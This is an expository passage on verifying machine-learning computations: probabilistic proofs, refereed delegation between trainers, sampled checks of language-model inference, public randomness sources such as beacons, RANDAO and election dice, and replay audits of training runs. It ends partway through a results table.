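Verifiers can catch rare errors with few samples if the prover first encodes its results in a way that turns one error into many. Suppose the task is to multiply 1, 2, 3 and 4 each by 3. The results 3, 6, 9 and 12 are the values of the polynomial 3x + 3 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The prover commits to the polynomial's values modulo 101 at all 101 points instead of just these four.

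Now suppose the prover claims 10 instead of 9. The polynomial through the four claimed results then has degree 3 and agrees with 3x + 3 only at 0, 1 and 3, so 98 of the 101 committed values are wrong. The verifier can compute the right value at any point by evaluating the input polynomial, x + 1, and multiplying by three. One random sample catches the error with 97% probability, compared with 25% if the prover had committed only to the four results.

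The prover could try to avoid this by committing to the correct values everywhere except at x = 2. The verifier therefore also tests whether the committed list follows a polynomial of degree at most 3, for example by checking that five random values lie on one such polynomial. It then computes the value at x = 2 from values at other random points instead of trusting that single entry.

Probabilistically checkable proofs extend this idea to whole computations. The prover encodes all the intermediate values, along with polynomials that let the verifier check steps such as multiplications. A 1992 theorem shows that the prover can rewrite any ordinary written proof of reasonable length so that the verifier needs to read only a fixed number of bits at random positions, however long the proof is. The verifier will reject a false claim at least half the time. In the same year, Joe Kilian combined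 these proofs with Merkle trees. The prover commits to the encoded proof, the verifier announces positions, and the prover opens them.

The encoding and the cryptography add a lot of work for the prover. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead of today's cryptographic proof systems at 10,000 times the original computation or more. For a network with 125 million parameters, it cites more than a minute to prove one run of the model and about 15 minutes to prove a single training step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* gives a typical overhead of 1,000 times or more. Newer systems are designed to reduce this overhead. *NANOZK*, for example, proves each layer of a language model separately.

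### Letting two provers find the error

Refereed delegation finds a single false step without an encoding. The client gives the same job to two provers. If their results differ, their computations must first diverge at some step. To find it, a referee asks both provers for a hash of their state halfway through. If the hashes match, the first divergence is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The referee repeats this on the remaining half. For a million steps, about 20 rounds narrow the search to one step, and the referee reruns only that step.

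If one of the two provers is honest, the referee always finds the false step, provided nobody can break the hash. The search involves no random choices, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by predicting the referee's questions.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed the method for ordinary computer programs. Arun and colleagues adapted it to machine learning, where a state can take up many gigabytes. Their protocol, Verde, first looks for the training step at which two trainers diverged. Hashing the state of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, which is too long to do after every step, so the trainers save only some of the states, called checkpoints.

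Suppose a run has 8,000 steps, and each trainer saves a checkpoint every 400 steps and sends the hashes of all 20. If the first seven match and the eighth differs, the trainers rerun steps 2,801 to 3,200, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 steps in which the new checkpoints first differ, saving a checkpoint after every step. In total, each trainer reruns 420 steps, about 5% of the run. With 100 checkpoints per round instead of 20, the share falls to about 1%, but storing 100 copies of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes a few terabytes.

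Even one training step may be too much for the referee, so Verde then narrows the dispute to one operation within the step, such as a matrix multiplication. For each operation, the trainers hash a record of what it does, which operations it takes its inputs from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The Merkle root of these records is also the checkpoint hash from the earlier search, so a trainer can't switch to a different account of the step. The referee finds the first record that differs:

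- If the operation itself or its connections differ, the referee compares them with the model the client specified.
- If an input differs, the referee asks for proof that it comes from the starting checkpoint or from an earlier operation on which both trainers agree.
- If only the output differs, the referee recomputes the operation.

By Arun and colleagues' estimate, checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

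Two honest trainers must get exactly the same bits, or the referee will treat a rounding difference as fraud. Computers round after every addition, so the order matters. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer does the addition first, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Different graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order. Its cost depends heavily on the model and the hardware:

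| Model and GPU | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters, A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

For the billion-parameter model on an A100, two trainers together use about 3.3 times as much computing time as one ordinary run, before any dispute. That is far less than a cryptographic proof takes. But RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs, usually with less precise numbers.

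The guarantee also requires at least one honest trainer. If both are dishonest and give different results, the referee exposes one of them and accepts the other's false result. If both give the same false result, there is no dispute to resolve. Arun and colleagues therefore call for a large pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as trainers renting machines in the same data center might. Both trainers also need the complete training data, so a developer that won't share its data with a competitor or contractor can't use the method.

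### Sampling a language model's answers

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* uses sampling where errors are likely to be common. A provider may charge for one model and secretly run a cheaper one. The two models then differ in most of their activations, the values that a network's neurons pass to the next layer. The protocol works as follows:

1. After training, somebody publishes a commitment to the model's weights. The protocol assumes that this commitment is correct.
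2. The provider runs the customer's query and sends the answer with a Merkle root of all the activations.
3. The customer sends a random number. It determines a path from a random output neuron through one random neuron in each layer back to the input.
4. For each neuron on the path, the provider opens its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights between them.
5. The customer recomputes each of these neurons from its inputs and accepts if all the values match.

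Testing separate neurons at random worked less well than testing paths, because the early layers of different models often behave almost identically. A path always includes late layers too, and it ends at the query, which the provider can't change.

The security argument assumes that two models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations, a property called trace separation. The soundness error is at most the probability that this assumption fails plus the probability that the path test misses the difference. The argument covers only a provider who runs another model and commits to that model's real activations. The researchers tested the assumption on image classifiers and on two versions of Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. They found measurable differences on every path, but used only 25 text sequences for the language model.

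A provider that invents activations is harder to catch. It could run the right model but change a single activation in a layer of 4,096, the width of Llama-2-7B's main layers. One random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the change, so the customer would need about 12,300 paths to catch it 95% of the time. At 3.4 megabytes per path, the openings would total about 42 gigabytes including duplicates, roughly three times the size of the model.

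The researchers also tried to forge activations, for example by swapping the scores of the most and least likely next words and adjusting the other values to fit. They report that none of the millions of paths they tested came close to the real activations. However, the customer checks whether the activations are consistent with each other, the weights and the query, not whether they match the real ones. Forged activations can differ greatly from the real ones and still be consistent over most of a path, so these experiments are weaker evidence of security than they seem.

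The main advantage is speed. The researchers compared their protocol with zkLLM, a zero-knowledge proof system for language models, on Llama-2-7B:

| | Sampling protocol | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's time | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, plus openings | 388 seconds |
| Proof size | about 3.4 megabytes | 183 kilobytes |
| Verifier's time | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |

zkLLM proves the entire computation and keeps the weights secret, while the sampling protocol reveals some weights and activations with every path. The researchers suggest using a zero-knowledge proof for the path alone, which should take much less time than proving the whole run, but they haven't built this.

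The protocol works best against a provider who routinely substitutes models, since even a low chance of detection per query adds up over many queries. *TensorCommitments* (2026) follows the same order of steps for language models but turns the activations into a polynomial, which the prover opens at points the verifier chooses.

If a hash of the commitment replaced the customer's random number, the provider could try different commitments until one produced a favorable path. The researchers leave a secure non-interactive version as an open problem, so for now somebody has to supply a fresh random number after every commitment.

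## Who supplies the randomness?

A prover must not be able to predict the challenge, and outsiders need evidence that the verifier didn't choose it. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues illustrate both requirements with a quality inspection in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (2019). A producer who can predict which items the inspector will test can falsify all the others. An inspector who secretly controls the selection and has an insider's help can find too few or too many faulty items while claiming to have sampled at random.

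Suppose 100 of the 1,000 entries in a list are false. A random sample of 29 misses all of them less than 5% of the time. But a verifier who knows which entries are false can protect the prover by picking 29 of the 900 true ones. A hostile verifier can pick mostly false entries, which makes the error rate look higher than it is, or entries that reveal the most confidential data. The positions alone don't show that the verifier chose them deliberately, because a random draw could have produced any 29 positions.

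If a live verifier draws the challenge, outsiders have to trust that the draw was random. Deriving the challenge from a hash of the commitment avoids this, but it allows grinding, where the prover tries many commitments until one gives a favorable challenge.

### Sealed seeds and coin tosses

A verifier can fix in advance which positions it will check by publishing the hash of a long random seed. After the prover commits, the verifier reveals the seed, and anyone can compute the positions from it. The verifier therefore cannot adapt the positions to what the prover committed.

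The verifier can still choose the seed before sealing it. If it knows where the false entries will be, and a random sample misses them 5% of the time, it needs about 20 attempts to find a seed whose sample misses them. To prevent this, the parties can derive the sampled positions by hashing the seed together with the prover's Merkle root. The verifier doesn't know the root when it seals the seed, and the prover doesn't know the seed when it computes the root. This still fails if the verifier leaks the seed, because the prover can then try different roots until the sample misses the false entries.

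In a coin toss, both parties contribute a random number:

1. The prover commits to its data and publishes the hash of a long random number a.
2. The verifier publishes a random number b.
3. The prover reveals a, and the verifier checks it against the hash.
4. Both combine the numbers with XOR, which gives 1 wherever the two bits differ. For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101.

The result is random if at least one party picked its number at random. However, the prover knows the result as soon as it sees b. If it is unfavorable, the prover can claim that its computer crashed and ask for a new toss. A cheater who passes one draw with probability 0.05 and can discard one draw passes with probability 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. With d discards and a probability of p per draw, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^(d+1), the same as for grinding with d + 1 attempts. With p = 0.05, 13 discards give the cheater a better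 than even chance.

Two parties can solve this problem with a rule that the prover fails the audit if it doesn't reveal its number. This is a good reason to let the prover reveal last. A verifier that revealed last could withhold its number to protect a cheater if the rule were then to accept the claim, or to block an honest prover if the rule were to reject it.

A coin toss still can't convince an outsider who suspects that the two parties are working together. The outsider needs randomness from a source other than those two parties.

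### Beacons

The US standards agency NIST runs a public randomness beacon. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, one aim is to prevent auditors from biasing selections or being accused of it. NIST's prototype publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. It signs and time-stamps each value and includes the hash of the previous one, so even the operator can't change an old value without detection.

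This protects the record after publication, but the operator could still know a value early or choose it. If the operator knows how an audit will use the next value, it can generate thousands of candidates and publish one that helps a cheating prover. Kelsey and colleagues propose adding unpredictable outside data to the values from time to time, so the operator can't compute them far in advance. Outsiders still can't verify some properties of the beacon's internal operation, which the proposal calls "promises."

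Combining two beacons reduces the need for trust. At noon, for example, beacons A and B each publish the hash of a random number that it will reveal a minute later. The user has to collect both hashes before either beacon reveals its number. The user then checks the revealed numbers against the hashes, and hashes the two numbers together with both noon values and a description of the planned audit. If A is honest, B can't adjust its number to A's.

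However, B can wait for A's number, compute the result and then not publish its own number. The draft procedure requires the user to abandon the attempt, so B can force a result to be discarded. Everyone can see that B failed to publish, but an auditor who tries again the next minute gives the cheater another chance. NIST was still developing the reference in January 2025.

A threshold beacon avoids this problem by giving each member of a group a share of a single key. The best known is drand, which Cloudflare describes as a set of servers that jointly produce random values at fixed intervals. According to drand's documentation, a minimum number of servers must cooperate, and no server knows the whole private key. In each round, the servers use their shares to sign a message that identifies the round. Once enough servers have signed, anyone can combine their partial signatures into a full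 signature and hash it to get the random value.

Each message has only one valid signature, so the value is the same whichever servers take part. If a group has 20 servers and needs 11 to sign, the beacon keeps working when nine drop out. If ten drop out, the beacon stops, but those ten can't change the value. Eleven colluding servers could compute all future values early, though they couldn't choose them. A prover working with them would know every challenge before committing.

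Who controls the group's servers matters more than how many there are, since eleven servers controlled by one company offer little protection. drand's security model also includes a special trust assumption about how the group compiles the list of its members' public keys. Because the signatures use elliptic curves, anyone who could compute discrete logarithms on drand's curve could predict every value.

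### Block hashes and RANDAO

Blockchains can supply randomness without an operator, but miners can bias it. Suppose an auditor announces that the hash of a certain future Bitcoin block will be the seed. A miner who finds that block can discard it if the hash is unfavorable, forfeiting the block reward.

Ethereum has a built-in beacon called RANDAO. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots and groups 32 slots into an epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes. For each slot, the system picks a participant to propose a block, with probability proportional to the participant's stake (the money it has deposited). The proposer signs the epoch number, and the system XORs the hash of that signature with the current random value. The value at the end of an epoch determines who proposes blocks in a later one.

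A proposer can't choose its contribution, because only one signature is valid. It can only publish its block or withhold it. Suppose the current value is 0110 and a cheater controls the last two slots, with contributions 1011 and 0001. It can calculate all four possible results in advance:

| Blocks published | Final value |
|---|---|
| neither | 0110 |
| only the first | 1101 |
| only the second | 0111 |
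| both | 1100 |

Whoever controls the last k slots can choose among 2^k outcomes. *Pseudo-MDPs* (Reynouard, 2025) gives the example of a proposer who will get two slots in the next epoch if it publishes its last block and five if it withholds it. By withholding, the proposer loses one block and gains three slots.

The same choice can help a cheating prover if an auditor uses RANDAO as the seed. The table shows the prover's chance of passing by the number of slots it controls at the end of the epoch.

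| Last slots controlled | Outcomes | If one draw passes 5% of the time | If one draw passes once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 9.75% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 18.5% | 1 in 250,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 33.7% | 1 in 125,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 80.6% | 1 in 31,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | almost certain | about 1 in 1,000 |

Most research on RANDAO is about how many extra blocks an attacker can win. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated the best strategy for an attacker that withholds only its own blocks while everyone else is honest. This attacker can propose 5.048% of the blocks with 5% of the stake, 10.19% with 10%, and 20.68% with 20%.

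*RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) reproduced these results and then varied the rewards. With equal rewards for all blocks, an attacker with 35% of the stake earns about 6% more than by behaving honestly. If five or more blocks in a row bring a large bonus, for example because the attacker can use them to manipulate a price, the gain is about 14% or 15%. The researchers describe this bonus as an illustration, not an estimate of current rewards.

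These gains look small because they are long-run averages. An attacker can do much better by targeting one particular draw. *Slot a la carte* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy, 2025) studies attackers who want to propose the block in one chosen slot and start preparing several epochs earlier. They use each epoch's result to keep control of the last slots in the following epochs, and they sometimes get the network to drop other participants' blocks. According to a summary of the work, *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, the largest staking pool at the time, with 28% of the stake, could choose among an average of 24 outcomes and win the chosen slot with 65% probability. With 33% of the stake, the probability rises to 99.5%.

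For an auditor, the number of outcomes the prover can choose from matters more than the extra blocks. Suppose a false claim passes on 5% of draws and the prover controls 28% of the stake. If the prover doesn't prepare and only uses the last slots it happens to get, the claim has about a 7.5% chance of passing. If the prover can choose from 24 outcomes, the chance is 71%.

The attack is also hard to prove, because the attacker gives up only 1.1 blocks on average and an occasional missing block looks like a network fault. Alpturer and colleagues find that longer epochs and penalties for missing blocks near the end of an epoch make manipulation less profitable. But they compare the penalties with what an attacker earns from blocks, and a false audit result may be worth far more.

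An auditor can compensate with a larger sample. If 10% of the entries are false, making 59 checks instead of 29 keeps the cheater's chance of escaping detection at 4.7%, even if the cheater can choose among 24 draws. But the auditor has to assume a limit on the number of draws, and participants who secretly cooperate could exceed it.

### Delay functions

Another way to prevent withholding is to keep the result unknown until it is too late to withhold anything. A verifiable delay function takes a fixed number of steps that must run one after another, so adding computers doesn't make it faster. It also produces a short proof that lets anyone check the result quickly.

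One such function squares a number repeatedly. If it starts with 5 and works modulo 77, it produces 25, 9, 4 and 16. Each squaring needs the previous result. Suppose participants have five minutes to publish their contributions, and repeatedly squaring the combined value then takes an hour. The last participant can still withhold its contribution, but it must decide without knowing which outcome is better.

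The delay has to be long enough even on the fastest hardware an attacker might have. If the attacker's machine is ten times faster than expected, a one-hour delay shrinks to six minutes, barely longer than the five-minute window. If it is 20 times faster, the delay shrinks to three minutes and no longer protects against the attacker, who can finish the computation before the window closes.

Squaring also has a shortcut for anyone who knows the factors of the modulus. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 · 11 can reduce the exponent modulo 60 and find that 1,000 squarings of 5 give 16, the same as four squarings. Real systems use a modulus with hundreds of digits, and users have to trust that nobody kept its factors.

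*Commit-Reveal²* (2025) randomizes the order in which participants reveal their contributions. Someone must still reveal last, but it is harder for a participant to arrange to be that person.

### Dice in Colorado

Election officials have a simpler way to produce public randomness. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly selected paper ballots with the reported results until they have strong enough evidence that the reported outcome is correct or have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the highest probability that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome, so it corresponds to the soundness error.

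The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out the procedure. For counties whose machines can export a record of the votes on each ballot card, it works as follows:

1. At least 32 days before the election, the state publishes the risk limits, which can't exceed 5% for statewide contests and 10% for countywide ones. By the Friday after the election, it selects the contests to audit.
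2. By 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, each county uploads its vote records and a manifest that lists where it stores every ballot, with a hash of each file. The paper ballots stay in sealed containers.
3. On the thirteenth day, the state holds a public meeting. Randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die, with one roll for each digit of a seed of at least 20 digits. If no members of the public attend, staff roll the die.
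4. The state publishes the seed immediately and enters it into a published random number generator based on the hash function SHA-256. By 11:59 p.m. the same day, it publishes the list of ballots to check.
5. Audit board members from at least two parties check the seals and retrieve the ballots, or watch county staff do so. The board records the votes, and the state compares them with the uploaded records. If the result doesn't meet the risk limit, the state selects more ballots.

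The seed has to be long because the rest of the procedure is predictable. With a four-digit seed, a cheater could calculate all 10,000 possible samples before the meeting and falsify records that appear in few or none of them. Twenty digits give 100 billion billion possible seeds, too many to go through. One honest roll isn't enough for the same reason. If somebody controlled the other 19 digits with loaded dice, only ten samples would be possible.

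The hashes can reveal changes only to the electronic records. If someone swapped paper ballots after the dice roll, the hashes would still match, so the audit also depends on the seals and on the records of who handled the containers.

Rule 25 requires the counties to send their hashes to the state, but it doesn't require the state to publish them before the dice roll. Without a public hash, an outsider can't be sure that a county's records were final by then. The Secretary of State can also change any of the audit requirements by order. In 2022, the state cited such an order when it scheduled the meeting for the tenth day after the election. Staff were to roll the dice while the public watched a live stream, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2022). In 2025, the state again scheduled the meeting for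 the thirteenth day, and the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) reports that the seed came from 20 separate dice.

### A checklist for public draws

Kelsey and colleagues recommend specifying everything about the use of a random value before it appears. An auditor who wants to convince outsiders should take these steps in order:

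1. Freeze the data and the rules. The prover commits to its data. The auditor writes down the source and time of the draw, the set to sample from, the sample size, the program that will select the sample and what happens if the source fails. The program must always give the same output for the same seed.
2. Timestamp both. The prover and the auditor publish hashes of the data and the rules in a place where independent parties can record when they arrived.
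3. Draw at the announced time. A beacon that publishes every minute offers 1,440 values a day. Someone who could choose among them afterward would turn a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing into 76%. If the auditor didn't publish the rules in advance, Kelsey and colleagues suggest using the noon value by default.
4. Publish the derivation. The auditor hashes the rules together with the beacon's value to get the seed, then hashes the seed with a counter to get as many positions as it needs. Anyone can repeat the calculation.
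5. Allow no second draw. If the source fails, the auditor uses the fallback in the published rules. If the prover doesn't respond, it fails the audit. If the results are unclear, the auditor can add more checks but must keep the ones it has already drawn.

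## Can a training run be replayed in random parts?

An auditor can check random parts of a training run by repeating them, provided the developer saved enough information to restart the run at those points. The developer divides the run into segments, saves a checkpoint at every boundary and commits to all the checkpoints. After a random draw of segments, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start of each one, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. Even when the developer is honest, the two often differ slightly because of rounding, so the auditor has to tell rounding differences from cheating.

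### What a checkpoint has to contain

In each training step, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which lists how the model's error would change with each weight. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Most optimizers also use information from earlier steps, so the weights alone aren't enough to resume a run.

Suppose a weight is 2, and the optimizer keeps a velocity for it. In each step, the optimizer multiplies the velocity by 0.9 and adds the gradient. If the old velocity and the gradient are both 1, the new velocity is 1.9, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight falls to 1.81. An auditor who doesn't have the old velocity and starts it at zero gets a weight of 1.9 instead. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two such numbers for every weight, so its checkpoints are about three times as large as the weights.

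Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, treat a checkpoint as the complete state of the computation. Together with the training rules, the developer has to fix the following:

| Item | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The segment starts from them |
| Optimizer state | It carries information over from earlier steps |
| Position in the learning-rate schedule | It sets the size of each update |
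| Batch order and position in the data | Different examples give different gradients |
| Random seeds and generator state | Training may randomly switch off neurons or alter images |
| Software versions and numerical precision | They affect how the computer rounds |

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh found in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that reusing a seed doesn't always give the same random numbers. In PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, five GPU models produced the same numbers when the program requested at most 40,960 at once. At 40,961, the oldest GPU produced different ones.

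Recording the position in the data can also take more than a single number. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) mix text from several sources and cut it into pieces of equal length. To resume, their training program needs the number of documents it has used from each source, the state of the generator that picks the next source, and the text left over from the last cut.

The commitment must cover all of this. If a developer could still choose the batch order after the draw, it could search for an order that leads to the committed end of a segment.

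### Why honest replays differ

Replay has the same problem as Verde's comparison of two trainers: different GPU models add numbers in different orders, and each order rounds differently.

GPUs may also combine operations, which can change the result by removing a rounding step. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 · 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. The computer gets 0 if it rounds the product to 1.02 before subtracting, but 0.0001 if it combines the two operations and rounds only at the end.

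Each step starts from the previous step's result, so these differences can grow. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of GPU with the same software, seed and data order, and the weights drifted apart. The drift was small compared with other sources of variation. By their measure of distance, changing the data order moved the weights about 120 times as far.

Donaghy and colleagues explain that a library's "deterministic mode" makes a computation give the same result every time on the same machine, but that another GPU model may still give a different one. An auditor can therefore either make sure that everyone gets identical results or accept results that are close enough.

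### Making every replay identical

Srivastava and colleagues had both parties compute with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. This removes most differences, because they first appear in the last digits. Rounding fails when the two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer computes 2.3501 and the auditor computes 2.3499, rounding to one decimal place gives 2.4 and 2.3.

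To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too. The trainer must not record every decision, though. If it computes 2.4001 and rounds down to 2.4, an auditor with 2.3999 who also rounded down would get 2.3. The trainer therefore marks values this close to the rounded number as "ignore", and the auditor rounds them normally.

With this method, every pair of the three GPU types produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the trainer had to store about 20 megabytes of rounding decisions per step, although the auditor needed only about 21 of those decisions.

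A dishonest trainer can choose the direction at those 21 places, which gives it about two million versions of each step. But all of them use the right data and settings and differ only by rounding errors. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice this way, though they leave open what else it could achieve.

Newer systems avoid these logs by fixing the order of every operation. RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues at Gensyn built for Verde, originally supported only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU. Gensyn has since used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on a cluster of machines. According to Donaghy and colleagues, anyone can replay any of its training steps on a single ordinary computer and get the same bits, whether it has an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or no GPU. They published all the training data and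 a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so many volunteers can each check a few steps.

To get the same bits on every machine, the RepOps library is limited to what the least capable machine can do. For example, Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes all other hardware do the same. Its random numbers depend only on the seed and a position in a list, regardless of the number of threads, and the order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs.

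Fixing the order of operations slows training because GPUs can't use their fastest methods. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a drop of about 20% in matrix multiplication speed. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode reduces throughput by up to 37.9%, and proposes schedules that recover part of the loss. Some developers accept the slowdown for reasons such as finding bugs and repeating experiments. *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. An auditor who uses the same hardware and software could replay such a run exactly.

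Xia and colleagues show that this can work with the 16-bit numbers common in language-model training. They replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and reproduced every bit. However, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

### OVIG

OVIG is a protocol for clients who pay a provider to fine-tune a model and can't insist on identical hardware. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, combine a tolerance for rounding differences with random checks by a committee:

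1. The client publishes the task, including the training rules, the random seeds, the segment length and the tolerance. It also publishes Merkle roots of the starting model and the data.
2. The provider trains the model and saves the state at every segment boundary. It then publishes one Merkle root for the final model and another for the ordered list of states.
3. A random value that appears later determines which segments the committee checks.
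4. The provider opens the states at both ends of these segments. Each committee member replays the segments and votes.
5. If all the segments pass, the provider receives its payment and gets its deposit back. If any segment fails, it loses the payment and some or all of the deposit.

The saved states form a chain in which adjacent segments share a state. A run of 10,000 steps with segments of 2,000 has five segments and six saved states. The state after step 4,000 is both the end of the second segment and the start of the third, so the provider can't use two different versions. The committee also checks that the first state matches the public starting model and that the last matches the model the client received. Without these checks, the provider could commit to five correctly computed segments from unrelated runs and deliver a model that came from none of them.

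### Why the seed needs a later random value

The committee derives its selection from an audit seed:

```
seed = H("audit", root of the final model, root of the states, later random value)
```

The later value can be a block hash or the output of a randomness beacon, as long as it appears after the provider has published both roots. Without this value, the provider could try different roots until the selection missed its false segments.

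Suppose a run of a million steps is divided into 500 segments, and the committee checks 25 of them. If the provider faked half the segments, a random draw misses all the faked ones about once in 63 million attempts. The provider can get another draw by changing the last digit of one weight in one saved state, which is within the tolerance but changes the root and therefore the seed. If it changes the last number it hashes, it can reuse nearly all its earlier hashing. An ordinary computer could then make several hundred million attempts in a day, which is almost certainly enough to find a draw that misses every faked segment. Requiring the replayed states to match bit for bit wouldn't prevent this, because the provider could vary the states it faked.

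With the later value, the provider gets a single draw and has a 1 in 63 million chance of passing.

### Comparing gradients

After replaying a segment, a committee member has two versions of the final state, its own and the provider's. It calculates the gradient for both on the same batch of data and takes the difference for each weight. It then sorts the differences from smallest to largest and compares them with limits at 23 percentiles across that range.

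The limits come from honest training. Before the provider starts, the client runs a few segments on several types of GPU, records the largest differences and multiplies them by three. Suppose this gives the following values:

| | Median | 98th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest differences | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Limits | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| Provider's segment | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.500 |

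The provider's segment fails because of its largest difference, although the other two values are within the limits. An average could hide a change that affects only a few weights. OVIG also limits the differences relative to the size of the gradient. To save time, the committee can compare a random sample of the gradient's entries, which it also selects after the commitment. With 200,000 of 24.9 million entries, the calculation takes 0.04 seconds instead of 7.3.

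Su and colleagues tested this on a language model with 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator, using ten types of GPU from NVIDIA and AMD. The provider cheated by leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing with less precision than agreed or altering the training data. In each test, the provider cheated on 200 of 1,000 segments, and the committee's check rejected exactly those 200.

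Honest segments sometimes failed in other tests. Before the limits were tripled, up to 0.43% of honest steps failed. With tripled limits from a slightly different setting, an average of 0.055% failed. The worst case was 1.1%, when limits from mathematics problems were used for general instructions.

These rates matter because one failed segment is enough to punish the provider. If each honest segment has a 0.055% chance of failing, an honest provider has about a 1.4% chance of failing an audit of 25 segments. If each has a 1.1% chance, the provider's chance rises to 24%. Su and colleagues assume a 0.5% chance for the whole audit. That assumption seems safe only if the client sets the limits for the exact task.

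### Deposits and costs

OVIG relies on penalties because checking 5% of the segments catches a provider who falsified only one of them just 5% of the time. Let p be the probability of catching a cheater and f the probability of punishing an honest provider. R is the payment, L the penalty, S the computing cost that cheating saves, and V any other benefit the provider gets from cheating successfully. Honesty pays better if

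```
(p − f)·(R + L) > S + (1 − p)·V
```

Suppose R is $1,000, p is 5% and f is 0.5%. A provider who skips one segment to save $2 would lose more than it gains on average, even without a penalty. If the false segment plants a backdoor worth $10,000 to the provider, L must exceed about $210,000. Su and colleagues calculate much smaller deposits for their own example, $493 if the committee checks 5% of the run and $2,436 if it checks 1%. A client who worries about sabotage would need a far larger deposit or many more checks.

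For a million-step run with segments of 2,000 steps, a committee of five and a 5% check, OVIG reportedly adds 14.3% to the computing time of unverified training. Five members who each replay 5% of the run repeat a quarter of its steps in total, which would add about 25% if replayed steps took as long as original ones. The 14.3% figure therefore implies that a replayed step takes a little over half as long. The calculation is based on measurements of shorter computations, not an actual million-step run, and leaves out the one-time work of setting the limits.

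Longer segments save a lot of storage. Keeping the state after every step would take 90.6 tebibytes, while keeping it after every 2,000 steps takes 46.5 gibibytes, or 1,996 times less. Both figures are for training a single 24.9-million-weight matrix of Qwen3-4B with an optimizer that keeps no velocities. States for the whole model would be much larger.

The protocol also depends on assumptions that a client may not be able to meet. Most committee members must be honest, and the provider must care more about money than about getting a false model accepted. Someone must set the limits honestly. The provider must give the committee access to the saved states and the training data, so OVIG offers no data privacy in disputes. It also doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's stored state.

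### SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method for scientists who want colleagues to confirm that a model was trained as described. It combines replay with a statistical test. The scientist publishes a complete plan for the run and trains the model. A second scientist trains a reference model from the same plan and compares statistics of the two runs, such as the size of the gradients.

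The scientist divides the run into segments of 50 steps and, at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), publishes a Merkle root of that epoch's checkpoints. A random value that appears afterward, such as the hash of the next block, selects segments to replay. The scientist keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

The error in the replay test is the distance between the verifier's result and the committed one, divided by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved by 10 units and the two results are 1 unit apart, the error is 0.1. The verifier sets the limit at ten times the largest error it finds when replaying its own honest run.

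Nguyen and colleagues tried this on three kinds of small neural network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. In one attack, the scientist trained only part of the run and made up the rest by copying earlier statistics and adding some noise. The statistical test couldn't distinguish these runs from honest ones, so detection depended on replay. The table compares the results for ten replayed segments with (1 − s)^10, where s is the share of made-up segments. This formula gives an upper limit on the chance that all ten replays miss the made-up segments.

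| Made-up share | Limit on runs that pass | Runs that passed |
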